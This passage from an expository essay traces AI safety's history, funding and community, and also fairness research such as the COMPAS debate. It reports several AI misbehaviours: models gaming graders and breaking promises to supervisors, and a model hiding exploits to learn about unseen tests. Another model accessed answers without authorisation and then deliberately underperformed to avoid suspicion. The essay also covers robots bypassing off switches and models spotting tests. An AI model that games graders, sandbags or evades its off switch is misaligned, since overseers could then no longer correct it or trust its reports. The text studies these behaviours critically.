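The restatement had drawbacks. An engineer can replace a vase and try again, but Bostrom's point was that nobody could try again after an extinction. A remedy that works on a block-moving program may also fail on a machine that understands the test. Amodei and colleagues recognized this risk in one of their own proposals, "trip wires", which are deliberate weaknesses that a well-behaved program would leave alone. They warned that a sufficiently capable program might notice the trap and avoid it. Other critics objected that the list of problems left out the institutions around the machine. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) uses real cases to re-examine three of the five problems with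 those institutions in mind.

### The off-switch game

Russell's work at Berkeley stayed closer to the original fear. In 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $5,555,550 over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI there under his direction, partly to establish AI safety as an academic field. Russell thought that engineers should stop giving machines fixed objectives and instead build machines that try to do what people want while remaining uncertain about what that is.

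In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used this idea to answer Omohundro's argument that a machine with a goal will resist being switched off. In their model, a robot has a plan and wants whatever is best for its user, but does not know exactly what the plan is worth to her. It can carry out the plan at once, bypassing its off switch; switch itself off, which is worth nothing to anyone; or defer, telling her about the plan and waiting for her to allow it or press the switch.

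Suppose the robot estimates that the plan is worth +10 to the user with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If the user never makes a mistake, she allows the good plan and stops the bad one:

- Acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
- Switching itself off: 0
- Deferring: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot therefore leaves its off switch alone, because a user who presses it gives the robot information. Soares and colleagues had tried to make a machine indifferent to its off switch by adjusting its rewards to compensate for being shut down. This robot needs no such adjustment, since it has a reason to keep the switch working.

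Now suppose that the user makes the wrong choice with probability e, whichever kind of plan it is. She allows the good plan with probability 1 − e and the bad one with probability e, so deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.4 × (−10) × e = 6 − 10e

This is more than 2 only if e is below 0.4. If the robot is 90 per cent sure that the plan is good, acting is worth 8 and deferring is worth 9 − 10e, so deferring is better only if the user's error rate is below 0.1. With equal stakes on both sides, the robot defers only to a user who is less likely to be wrong than it is, so a robot that is completely certain will bypass any user who sometimes makes mistakes.

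Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed, more generously, that the user errs mostly when little is at stake, but found the same conflict between the robot's confidence and the user's fallibility. They pointed out that deferring is not always desirable, since it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car to offer an off switch to a toddler riding alone to preschool. A robot that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants defers more often but is less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from.

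The result depends on the robot having the right kind of uncertainty for long enough. In the model, the user's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needed, and then decide for itself. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls some of the original mathematical assumptions "typically not realistic" and works out the robot's choice for any pattern of beliefs and human errors.

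The model includes only one person, whose wishes are fixed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested that, at the extreme, she could represent the human race and the robot all AI systems, but they left adding a second human to future work. If a hospital's manager holds the switch, for example, the robot learns nothing about what the patients want. The model also does not settle who should hold the switch.

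### Learning from people's choices

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind turned the idea of learning what people want into a practical method. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, started from tasks for which nobody could easily write down a reward, such as teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip. Their system worked in a loop:

1. The program acts in its simulated world, trying to maximise a predicted reward.
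2. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
3. A second neural network, the reward predictor, adjusts itself to fit the person's choices, and the program trains on the new predictions.

The predictor gives each clip a total reward, R₁ or R₂, and estimates the probability that the person will prefer the first clip as

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

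If the first clip's total is 2 and the second's is 1, the probability that the person picks the first is about 0.73. If the person picks the second, the predictor raises its estimate for that clip and lowers its estimate for the other. In chess, the gap between two players' ratings similarly gives the chance that one will beat the other.

With human feedback on less than 1 per cent of its interactions, the program learned most of the robotics and Atari tasks that Christiano and colleagues tried. Teaching it the backflip took about an hour of a person's time. The method was an answer to the problem of scalable oversight. Legg, who had told Yudkowsky in 2008 that safety research needed a concrete design to work on, was one of the paper's six authors. The method also led to its own form of reward hacking. OpenAI reported that a simulated hand meant to grasp an object learned to place itself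 between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to be holding the object.

The people in this system were contractors, who received a task description of one or two sentences and spent three to five seconds on each comparison. The program fitted a single reward to all their answers and assumed that 10 per cent of those answers were random. If two contractors wanted different things, the program could treat their disagreement only as error or as a near tie. The system involved more people than the off-switch game, but it still treated them as having one set of wishes, and the company wrote their instructions.

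By then both companies had safety teams. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) set out DeepMind's plan to extend the method, and OpenAI applied it to language models, which learn to predict text. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small language model trained this way to those of GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times its size. ChatGPT, released that November, used a similar method. The technique's inventors had presented it as a step towards aligning machines with human values, and it had now helped make a product that the public wanted. This gave safety researchers a secure place inside the companies, but it also made their contribution to safety hard to separate from their contribution to the AI race that worried many of them. Amodei and Olah had left OpenAI before ChatGPT's release and helped to found Anthropic in 2021.

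Researchers could also test Bostrom's treacherous turn on language models. In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour, but the researchers had planted it, so the experiment did not show that it would arise by itself.

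### What became of the five problems

The best evidence that something similar can arise by itself concerns reward hacking. During training, an automated grader scores a model's work. A model that tries to please the grader will behave the same as one that tries to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) presents a way to tell them apart by changing what the model has learned about the grader.

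Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run without safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. These taught one copy that the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and taught the other the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool in a coding task that it could finish only by breaking the promise.

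| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the documents had the grader rewarding task completion | Broke it when they had the grader rewarding honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78, so the later version's honesty depended far more on what it had learned about the grader. The same pattern appeared in conflicts over trivial choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. The grader's influence grew during training, while the outcomes of conflicts between users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law changed comparatively little. Højmark and colleagues also tested an open model, gpt-oss-120b, before and after others had trained it to cheat on tests. On one question of coding style, its average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

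The study is limited to coding tasks, and on two of the four main tests of coding style the increase was smaller and the evidence mixed. The method also did not always identify whom a model had been trained to please. When Højmark and colleagues trained a model to please users, it still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests, though they attribute this to that model's training. The versions tested also lacked the safety training that OpenAI gives its released products. But the experiment compares how the same model behaves when given opposite information, so it gives better evidence of cause than a collection of alarming transcripts would.

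Højmark and colleagues also review other work from 2025 and 2026 that bears on the rest of the list. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had hidden exploits in its interim submissions to find out about tests it was not supposed to see. This was reward hacking, and also a kind of unsafe exploration, since the model was experimenting on the system that was testing it. Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos model had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task and then handed in a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This was a failure of oversight, and the unauthorised access resembles a side effect if the model's objective left out permission, as the cleaning robot's left out vases. On distributional shift, researchers in 2025 found preliminary evidence that training against misbehaviour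 carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders.

Reading a model's written reasoning catches only some of this. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the network's internal activity found signs that the model was taking a grader into account in about 5 per cent of the episodes sampled, though neither the prompt nor its reasoning mentioned one. Models also recognise tests, as Amodei and colleagues had feared when they proposed trip wires. Højmark and colleagues planted their false information through training because a model that read it in a prompt might treat it as a trick. When they did give GPT-5.5 such a conflict, it treated it as a test and wrote the code the user would want.

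## Who makes up the community, and how does it decide what is true?

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimates that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. Many of them read the same websites, depend on funding from the same foundation and have friends in common. Scholars call such a group an epistemic community because its members share values and standards for what counts as knowledge, and use these to influence policy.

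### Transhumanists, rationalists and effective altruists

The community's oldest strand is transhumanism, the movement to improve human beings through technology. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. Many transhumanists wanted superintelligent machines in their future, so those who came to fear them mostly tried to make them safe rather than give them up. The philosopher Émile Torres worked on AI safety within this movement before becoming one of its fiercest critics. Torres told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that even the most pessimistic members still want such machines and only think humanity is not ready for them.

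According to Campos and Schiff, much of this subculture became the rationalist community in the late 2000s and early 2010s. Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009, and its members still treat "The Sequences", his long series of essays on reasoning, as a core text. They prize uncomfortable truths and prefer calculation to intuition. They state beliefs as probabilities and revise them by a fixed rule. Suppose a member thinks a claim is 20 per cent likely, which is odds of 1 to 4. She then finds evidence that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so she multiplies the odds by three to get 3 to 4, or about 43 per cent.

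Academics at Oxford coined the name "effective altruism" in 2011 for a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. At first its members mostly paid for malaria nets and deworming pills, and some donated a kidney. They could count the results of malaria nets, unlike those of research on superintelligence.

Longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, made reducing extinction risk look better than funding health charities. Its supporters argue that future people matter as much as people alive now, that there may be vastly more of them, and that people today can affect their lives. Suppose a trillion people could live in the future if humanity survives. A grant that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million would then save a million lives on average, more than any health charity could save with the same money. The argument's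 weak point is that nobody can check whether a grant lowered the risk by that much, or whether it made extinction slightly more likely. But worry about AI does not depend on this calculation, because people alive now have reason enough to care if a machine might kill everybody within a few decades.

Campos and Schiff date a change of leadership to 2015 and 2016, when influence moved from Yudkowsky's institute to people close to effective altruism, above all Amodei, Christiano and Karnofsky. The new leaders thought the technical problem was less hopeless than Yudkowsky believed, and that AI would improve gradually enough for researchers to learn as they went. These views made it reasonable to work inside the companies building AI.

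### The money

The community's donors funded AI development as well as warnings about it. Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg to Peter Thiel, the lead donor to Yudkowsky's institute. Thiel became DeepMind's first investor.

Karnofsky, who had criticised the institute in 2012, started an AI programme at Open Philanthropy in 2016. By 2023 it had granted $330 million, about fifty times what the Future of Life Institute awarded in 2015. The money trained young researchers, paid for conferences and fellowships, and supported both Yudkowsky's institute and Bostrom's. Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, reported that the organisation had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups "navigating transformative AI". Transformer discloses that Coefficient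 Giving is its main funder.

The most disputed grant was $30 million to OpenAI. Some in the community say that it helped OpenAI succeed and so brought dangerous AI closer. Defenders, including Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune Open Philanthropy gives away, reply that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere and that the grant gave the donor some influence over its attention to safety. The first argument is an example of what effective altruists call counterfactual reasoning, which judges a grant by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. The two arguments are in tension, because a company that can easily replace a donor has little reason to listen to one. Campos and Schiff point out that environmental donors can at least measure water quality or carbon dioxide, whereas donors who want to prevent an unprecedented catastrophe have no such measurements.

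In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, who had made a fortune from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, backed a much bolder funder, the Future Fund, which gave heavily to effective altruist and longtermist projects. Nick Beckstead, who worked there, wrote that better forecasts about AI would change how the fund allocated "hundreds of millions of dollars (or more)". In November FTX went bankrupt, and the fund's staff resigned.

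### Four places to make knowledge

The sudden money led Shazeda Ahmed, then a researcher at Princeton, to study the community. She told Hendrix that she had noticed a tightly clustered group at AI events since her student days at Berkeley, and wondered what it would do with more money. She also asked her co-authors why the work would still matter if the whole community had dissolved by 2023. It had not, and by 2024 she thought it was bigger than ever. The community therefore held together without the Future Fund's money, although Open Philanthropy continued to fund it.

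Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang published *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* in the journal First Monday in April 2024. They asked how the community develops and maintains itself, and looked for the answer in four kinds of activity:

- **Web forums and career advice.** Their opening example is an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, and chooses a career in AI to reduce its risks. At a technology company she goes on reading the forums for ideas about safety.
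- **Forecasting.** Members estimate when powerful AI will arrive and how likely it is to end in disaster, and funders use the estimates.
- **Research papers.** These turn a feared future into something a reader can inspect now. In August 2026 *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a conference paper in sociology, listed some of the ways, such as "existence proofs" and "stress tests". Hubinger and colleagues' models with planted hidden behaviour are an existence proof, since they showed that such a model is possible.
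- **Prize competitions.** A funder names a question and pays for the best answers. In 2024, for example, the Center for AI Safety's *USD250k in prizes SafeBench competition announcement* (2024) offered three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000 for tests of AI safety, on condition that they clearly separate safety from general ability.

These activities support one another. A forecast gives a student a reason to change career, a grant pays for her paper, and the next forecaster can cite that paper. Ahmed and her colleagues concluded that nobody can evaluate the community's claims without understanding how its moral convictions merged with its claims to knowledge.

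The study describes one community and, by design, doesn't examine others in depth, so readers can't judge from it how unusual these habits are. Physicists also have their own websites, prizes and job networks. Ahmed gave better evidence of a difference in the interview. When a philosopher asked her whether members disclose their links, as researchers with industry money often must, she said it was nearly the opposite, because she and her colleagues had seen forum posts proposing not to mention a project's connection to effective altruism. She also said that some professors who wanted time away from teaching took Future Fund grants without looking into the ideas behind the money.

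### How a fear became 15 per cent

One of the Future Fund's prizes shows how the community turns a moral concern into a number. In September 2022, Beckstead's *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that changed the fund's assumptions about AI.

Beckstead began by naming present problems such as algorithmic bias, and then two "formidable new problems": AI systems might pursue power and cause people to lose control of the future, or a few people with an edge in AI might gain massive power and misuse it.

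He then chose events precise enough to be assigned probabilities. He defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly as AI that could do any job as well as a human worker for $25 an hour or less. The main event, conditional on AGI arriving by 2070, was that humanity goes extinct or drastically curtails its future potential because it loses control of AGI.

For the probability he drew on a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who had split the danger into six claims and estimated each on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

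| Claim | Carlsmith's estimate in 2021 |
|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans and acts strategically, at an affordable cost, by 2070 | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making it attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power in very damaging ways | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

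Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities gives about 5 per cent. Beckstead's question assumes that AGI arrives, and leaving out Carlsmith's first claim to match it gives about 8 per cent. Beckstead thought Carlsmith's reasoning sound but his total "perhaps somewhat low", and his own estimate was 15 per cent. He also gave AGI a 20 per cent chance of arriving by 2043 and a 60 per cent chance by 2100.

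Finally, he offered $500,000 to anyone who published an analysis that moved his estimate from 15 per cent down to 7 or up to 35. Moving to 7 per cent divides the odds by about 2.3, while moving to 35 per cent multiplies them by about 3, so a sceptic could win with a slightly weaker argument than an alarmist needed.

When asked whether his figures rested on detailed models and strong regularities, Beckstead said no. They were his own "fair betting odds", meaning he would be roughly indifferent between the two sides of a bet at those odds. Nobody could hold him to such a bet, because the winner would have no one to collect from. He arranged for a panel of superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, to independently review some entries, but noted that their records covered only shorter-term events.

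Turning concerns into events that could be given probabilities mattered more than the arithmetic. Beckstead's list gave no probability for concentration of power, one of the two dangers he had named, so nobody could win $500,000 by arguing that it was more or less likely. The list also left out algorithmic bias. One reader pointed out that an essay would win nothing for showing that the fund was right about AI but should focus on a different part of the problem. Beckstead replied that he had started with something the fund could judge "relatively cleanly".

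An advantage of this method is that a foundation that publishes a number and pays people to argue against it tells its critics exactly what would change its mind, which few foundations do. But a figure such as 15 per cent is easily repeated without its explanation, and newspaper readers may mistake one man's judgement for a measurement.

After the bankruptcy, Beckstead wrote that the prizes would very probably never be paid and referred contestants to Open Philanthropy, which opened its own competition in March 2023. Schukraft (2023), who ran it, reported 135 entries. Six winners shared $225,000, according to *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. Before the deadline, Schukraft had told a forum user that he too worried about groupthink. He expected most entries to come from people who shared his colleagues' basic worldview, and he thought judges might miss a good point made in an unfamiliar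 style. A commenter under *Announcing the winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI* asked whether any entry had changed a judge's mind in the ways the rules described.

Open Philanthropy gave another $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament, held from June to October 2022, in which specialists and superforecasters debated the risks of human extinction. The typical AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the typical superforecaster at about 0.4 per cent. Months of argument did little to close the gap. The result challenged Open Philanthropy's own worldview. But the superforecasters' record on AI has not been good since. Both they and the specialists gave an AI less than one chance in ten of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and two companies' systems reached that standard in July of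 that year.

### Counting the field

McAleese counted full-time equivalents, so that two people working half-time make one:

| Kind of work | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 300 | 600 |
| Policy, governance and advocacy | 100 | 500 |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 |

Technical research doubled in three years, while non-technical work grew fivefold. Campos and Schiff describe the same turn towards policy after the release of ChatGPT. The largest employer on McAleese's lists is the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, a government body with about 75 people.

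McAleese made the count by listing organisations and estimating the safety staff of each from its website, LinkedIn and its publications. He called each final figure an intuitive guess. He included only teams that work full-time on safety, which is why OpenAI appears with just 15 technical researchers. One reader thought Google DeepMind had more than 40 safety researchers, not 30, and another said the lists left out dozens of organisations.

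A third reader noticed that McAleese now estimated that the field had more than 100 technical researchers in 2016, whereas his 2022 post had estimated fewer than 50. The reader suggested that if each new count finds people whom earlier counts missed, the 2025 total may be far too low. McAleese partly explained the difference by noting that his new model assumes every organisation has always had its current number of staff. This inflates the estimates for early years but doesn't suggest that the 2025 total is too low. It also makes growth before 2022 look slower than it was.

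McAleese's lists are a weaker guide to the community that Ahmed studied than they seem, because they include 50 officials at the European AI Office, and 15 people each at the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which work largely on harms that AI already causes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote Ahmed and her colleagues' description of AI safety practitioners as people generally interested in preventing "catastrophic long-term events", and many people on McAleese's lists would not recognise themselves in it. McAleese's fitted growth rates, 21 per cent a year for technical staff and about 30 per cent for the rest, imply a projected total of roughly 1,400 in 2026.

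Demand for training places has grown faster than the field. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years, and the publication Transformer compares its admission rate to Harvard's.

### The charge of insularity

In 2023 Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson described AI safety as a "near-monoculture", and Campos and Schiff think the rationalist style is partly responsible. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on AI safety and anti-Black racism, calls the community "dynamic, yet insular" and says it developed its own terms and sources mainly outside universities.

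Transformer reports that researchers cluster in London and around San Francisco, and that many live with, work with and date one another. Much of the money for training new researchers comes from a small circle of like-minded donors. METR, which tests AI companies' models, began inside a non-profit run by Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, and some of METR's own researchers came from the leading companies. Alex Altair, who recently hired for a research team, said it is "just so much easier" to take on someone he already knows.

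None of this shows that any result is wrong. The danger is that researchers will find what they expect to find, and that their reviewers expect it too. A group of researchers made this point about studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly works against its developers. They compared these studies to attempts fifty years ago to teach apes language, in which investigators read too much into the animals' behavior. They wrote that most papers on scheming come from a small, overlapping set of authors who already believed that superintelligence might be near. The critics want better evidence because they take the risk seriously.

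Members of the community reply that outsiders left them no choice. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, says that until recently most academics thought alignment was "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, compared their attitude to suspicion of someone recruiting for a religion. American government agencies are still reluctant to fund such work. This explains well how the community became separate, but it is a weaker reason to stay separate, because Saphra also says that safety is now a "super, super hot topic" among students.

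The practical argument for publishing informally is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier "is like three years in the rest of the world". Overworked reviewers also increasingly have ChatGPT do their reviews, and peer review doesn't reliably catch speculation. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil examined 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found bold, often unsubstantiated claims and speculative calculations of catastrophe. Sending the same papers to journals would therefore not be enough, and it would help more if people with no stake in a result repeated the experiment.

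The community's best reply is that its forums invite criticism, and the posts by McAleese and Beckstead are good examples. Commenters on McAleese's post attacked his model, doubted his figures for particular companies and found an organisation he had listed twice, which he agreed to correct. Academic authors rarely get such attention in public. But the critics mostly accept the community's premises. To join the Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, people must win the trust of existing members, and working on alignment for a living is not enough. Krueger has warned that some established researchers who look at LessWrong see confident amateurs and leave.

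"Monoculture" is also misleading if it suggests that everyone agrees. Members have fought for years over whether to work for AI companies, whether Open Philanthropy should have funded OpenAI, and whether governments should halt development. But they share a way of arguing that uses probabilities, counterfactuals and imagined futures. An outsider whose evidence is a lawsuit, or an interview with someone a program has harmed, has trouble joining a debate on those terms.

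The community's makeup may also cause political problems. Campos and Schiff call it an elite-led project, unlike the mass movements for the climate or animal welfare. After a violent attack in 2026, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argued that the violence may have been a foreseeable result of warning about extinction before building a broad coalition that could turn people's anger into politics. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development, condemned the attack. One attack is weak evidence for this theory, but the community did spend far longer persuading engineers and donors than voters.

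### Written rules, and research on people

Some researchers now want the community to write down what it will accept as knowledge. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) argues that most AI researchers want to show that a system can do something, and a good average score is enough to show it. Safety researchers have to show that a system will not do something, even under pressure, so one failure in a thousand matters. Navaie borrows from aviation and nuclear power the principle that safety claims need stronger evidence when the possible failure is more severe. The proposed code has eight principles, including independent verification, and a scoring scheme that conferences, funders and laboratories could use. It also sets out four levels of disclosure, because some findings are dangerous or commercially secret.

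As a first test, Navaie checked ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations seriously, and four reported worst cases or attacks on the system. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its central claim. With so few papers in the sample, the true share that do could be as high as 28 per cent. Navaie was also the only person to score the papers, and he has proposed a code to fix the fault he was looking for. The test is also hard on new work, because a paper that announces a result can seldom cite a replication of it. It is fairer to ask for an outside audit before publication. Navaie recognises that a laboratory that adopts the code alone will publish more slowly than its rivals, so he looks to institutions that could make many laboratories adopt it together.

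The community's preferred kinds of evidence can also leave out the people AI affects. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them about studies that collect data directly from people, such as experiments, interviews and fieldwork. Researchers from every background valued such studies, but technical researchers valued them less than others did and worked less often with people from other disciplines. The barriers respondents felt most were time, money and finding participants, and many also described pressure from supervisors and institutions. One interviewee complained of colleagues' obsession with a single metric and called a typical scale from 0 to 100 "totally arbitrary".

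Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference that brings safety and ethics researchers together. Seven in ten respondents were academics, and those who agreed to an interview were probably already interested in the subject. Researchers who never attend such conferences may well value studies of people less, so the real divide could be wider.

Safety researchers do use people, for instance by having contractors compare a model's answers. Bo and colleagues object that such work uses people as a training signal without studying how the system affects them. They cite a precedent from explainable AI, which tries to make programs give reasons for their outputs. Researchers in that field built many methods on the assumption that explanations would help people make better decisions. When others later tested this on users, some explanations made people rely too heavily on the machine and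 make worse decisions.

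## Why did AI ethics grow up as a separate field?

AI ethics is the field that studies the harms of AI systems in use, especially to disadvantaged groups. Many of its early researchers met on 12 December 2014 at a one-day workshop in Montreal on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning. Less than a month later, the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico for people who wondered whether AI might escape human control. Both meetings were about the same technology, but the researchers in Montreal were worried about decisions software was already making about jobs, loans and policing.

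### Discrimination that nobody intends

Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum described the problem of biased software in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), before machine learning was in common use. One of their cases was the software that American travel agents used to book flights. It ranked flights by rules that looked neutral but favoured the large airlines behind the software, and agents tended to book whatever appeared on the first screen. Friedman and Nissenbaum distinguished three kinds of bias: prejudices that already exist in society, distortions caused by technical limits such as screen size, and biases that appear only when people use a program in a setting its designers did not expect.

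Machine learning made old prejudices easier to copy. Companies had begun to search their records for patterns that predict, for example, which borrowers will repay. If loan officers used to turn away women, a program that learns from their decisions will turn away women too. A 2008 paper by Dino Pedreshi, Salvatore Ruggieri and Franco Turini seems to have been one of the first on the subject, according to *Observing and Recommending from a Social Web with Biases* (2016). Researchers used data mining to look for discrimination as well as to prevent it. Their programs extracted rules from past decisions and ranked them by measures from the law. If a bank refuses 10 per cent of all applicants in one city but 30 per cent of the women, the refusal rate for women is three times the general one, so an investigator would look at that rule early. *Simultaneous Discrimination Prevention and Privacy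 Protection in Data Publishing and Mining* (2013) covers the harder case of records that leave out race but contain other facts that reveal it.

*Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) explained why American law was poorly prepared for such programs. The discrimination usually arises from how a program works in use, without any programmer intending it, so victims have trouble finding the source or explaining it to a court. The law also rests on two theories that conflict here. Under the anticlassification theory, nobody should treat people differently because of race or sex. Under the antisubordination theory, the law should end practices that keep a group in an inferior position. A programmer who corrects for past prejudice may have to take race into account, which works against subordination but also classifies people by race.

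This history supports the thesis of Andrus and colleagues, with a complication. The early data-mining researchers started from standard datasets, such as German credit records, rather than from a scandal, and the field had no famous failure of its own until some years later. But they took their idea of harm from laws that legislators had written after long experience of discrimination.

In 2014 a review ordered by President Obama concluded that decisions based on big data could discriminate even if nobody meant them to, and called for more technical expertise to stop this. The organisers of the Montreal workshop presented it as a response to that call in NeurIPS's *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*. They asked how a program could classify people accurately without discriminating, and whether anyone could test an existing program for compliance with a policy.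 The mathematician Cathy O'Neil, who had left a company job in 2011 to study these questions, described the day in mathbabe's *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014) and was delighted that the workshop had happened at all.

### The COMPAS scores

The field's best-known case came in May 2016, when ProPublica published "Machine Bias", its investigation of COMPAS, a program that Northpointe sold to American courts to estimate whether a defendant would commit another crime. Defendants in Broward County, Florida, answered a questionnaire on arrival at the jail, and the program gave each a score from 1 to 10. The county used the scores mainly in deciding whom to release before trial.

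ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* sets out the method. Reporters obtained the scores from 2013 and 2014, matched them with criminal records by name and date of birth, and looked for a new arrest within two years. They counted any score above 4 as "higher risk", because Northpointe's own guide said that supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores. The figures for Black and white defendants were:

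| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Had a new arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Higher-risk score, among those with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| Low-risk score, among those with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest, among those with a higher-risk score | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica objected to the unequal mistakes in the third and fourth rows. A Black defendant who was not arrested again was nearly twice as likely as a white one to have a higher-risk score. Northpointe replied that the right test was the last row, which showed that a higher-risk score was about equally reliable for both races. The criminal justice researchers Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp supported the company in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They found that a given score meant about the same likelihood of a new arrest for a Black defendant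 as for a white one.

Both calculations were correct. As with the imaginary triage program, imperfect warnings cannot be equally reliable for two groups and also have equal error rates when the groups' arrest rates differ. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, put this in one equation:

False-alarm rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − r)/r × (1 − m)

Here p is the share of the group with a new arrest, r is the share of warnings that prove right, and m is the share of reoffenders whom the program misses. For all defendants together, r was 61 per cent and m was 37 per cent. Suppose COMPAS had achieved exactly those figures in both groups:

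- Black defendants: 0.51/0.49 × 0.39/0.61 × 0.63 = 0.42
- White defendants: 0.39/0.61 × 0.39/0.61 × 0.63 = 0.26

Most of the gap that ProPublica found would have remained. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general version, in which the standards are compatible only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal rates. Their proof applies to any way of estimating risk, so a court that replaced the software with its judges' estimates would face the same conflict.

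The right standard depends on how a court uses the scores, so the equation alone cannot determine it. Chouldechova stressed that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. If a high score means a harsher penalty, a higher rate of false alarms for Black defendants means harsher penalties for those who would not have reoffended. Federal probation officers use another program partly to decide who needs help, so a high score there may be closer to a benefit. For decisions about jail, ProPublica had the stronger moral case, because the scores' average reliability does not help a person whom a court wrongly detains.

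The data both sides used also counted arrests rather than crimes. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, some of the difference between 51 and 39 per cent comes from the police, and a program that predicts arrests accurately will reproduce that disparity. Canadian researchers quoted by ProPublica, who had studied a similar score, suspected that bias in the justice system might distort the measurement of reoffending. No fairness formula can correct for this without evidence from outside court records.

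### A conference of its own

In February 2018 the organisers of several workshops, including the one that began in Montreal, combined them into a conference at New York University's law school. ACM FAccT (2018) announced more than 450 participants from computer science, statistics, the social sciences and law. The conference was called FAT*. Benthall explained in *Critical reflections on FAT* 2018* that programmers use the asterisk to stand for anything, so the name covered more than machine learning. One paper, by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men.

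The conference joined the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computer scientists, in 2019. According to *Critiquing and rethinking at ACM FAT 2020* (2020), the next year's meeting in Barcelona had separate tracks for law and for the social sciences and humanities, and sessions for criticism of the field's own blind spots. The conference took its present name, FAccT, soon afterwards. *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022) described the conference's subject as the values embedded in sociotechnical systems.

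AI ethics developed through conferences where lawyers and sociologists reviewed papers alongside engineers. AI safety still had no peer-reviewed conference of its own in 2025, and its researchers built their reputations largely on their own forums, with funding from a few foundations. A young researcher who wanted to be taken seriously in one field had little reason to publish where people in the other would see the work. This probably kept the fields apart as much as any disagreement about extinction did.

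### The quarrel

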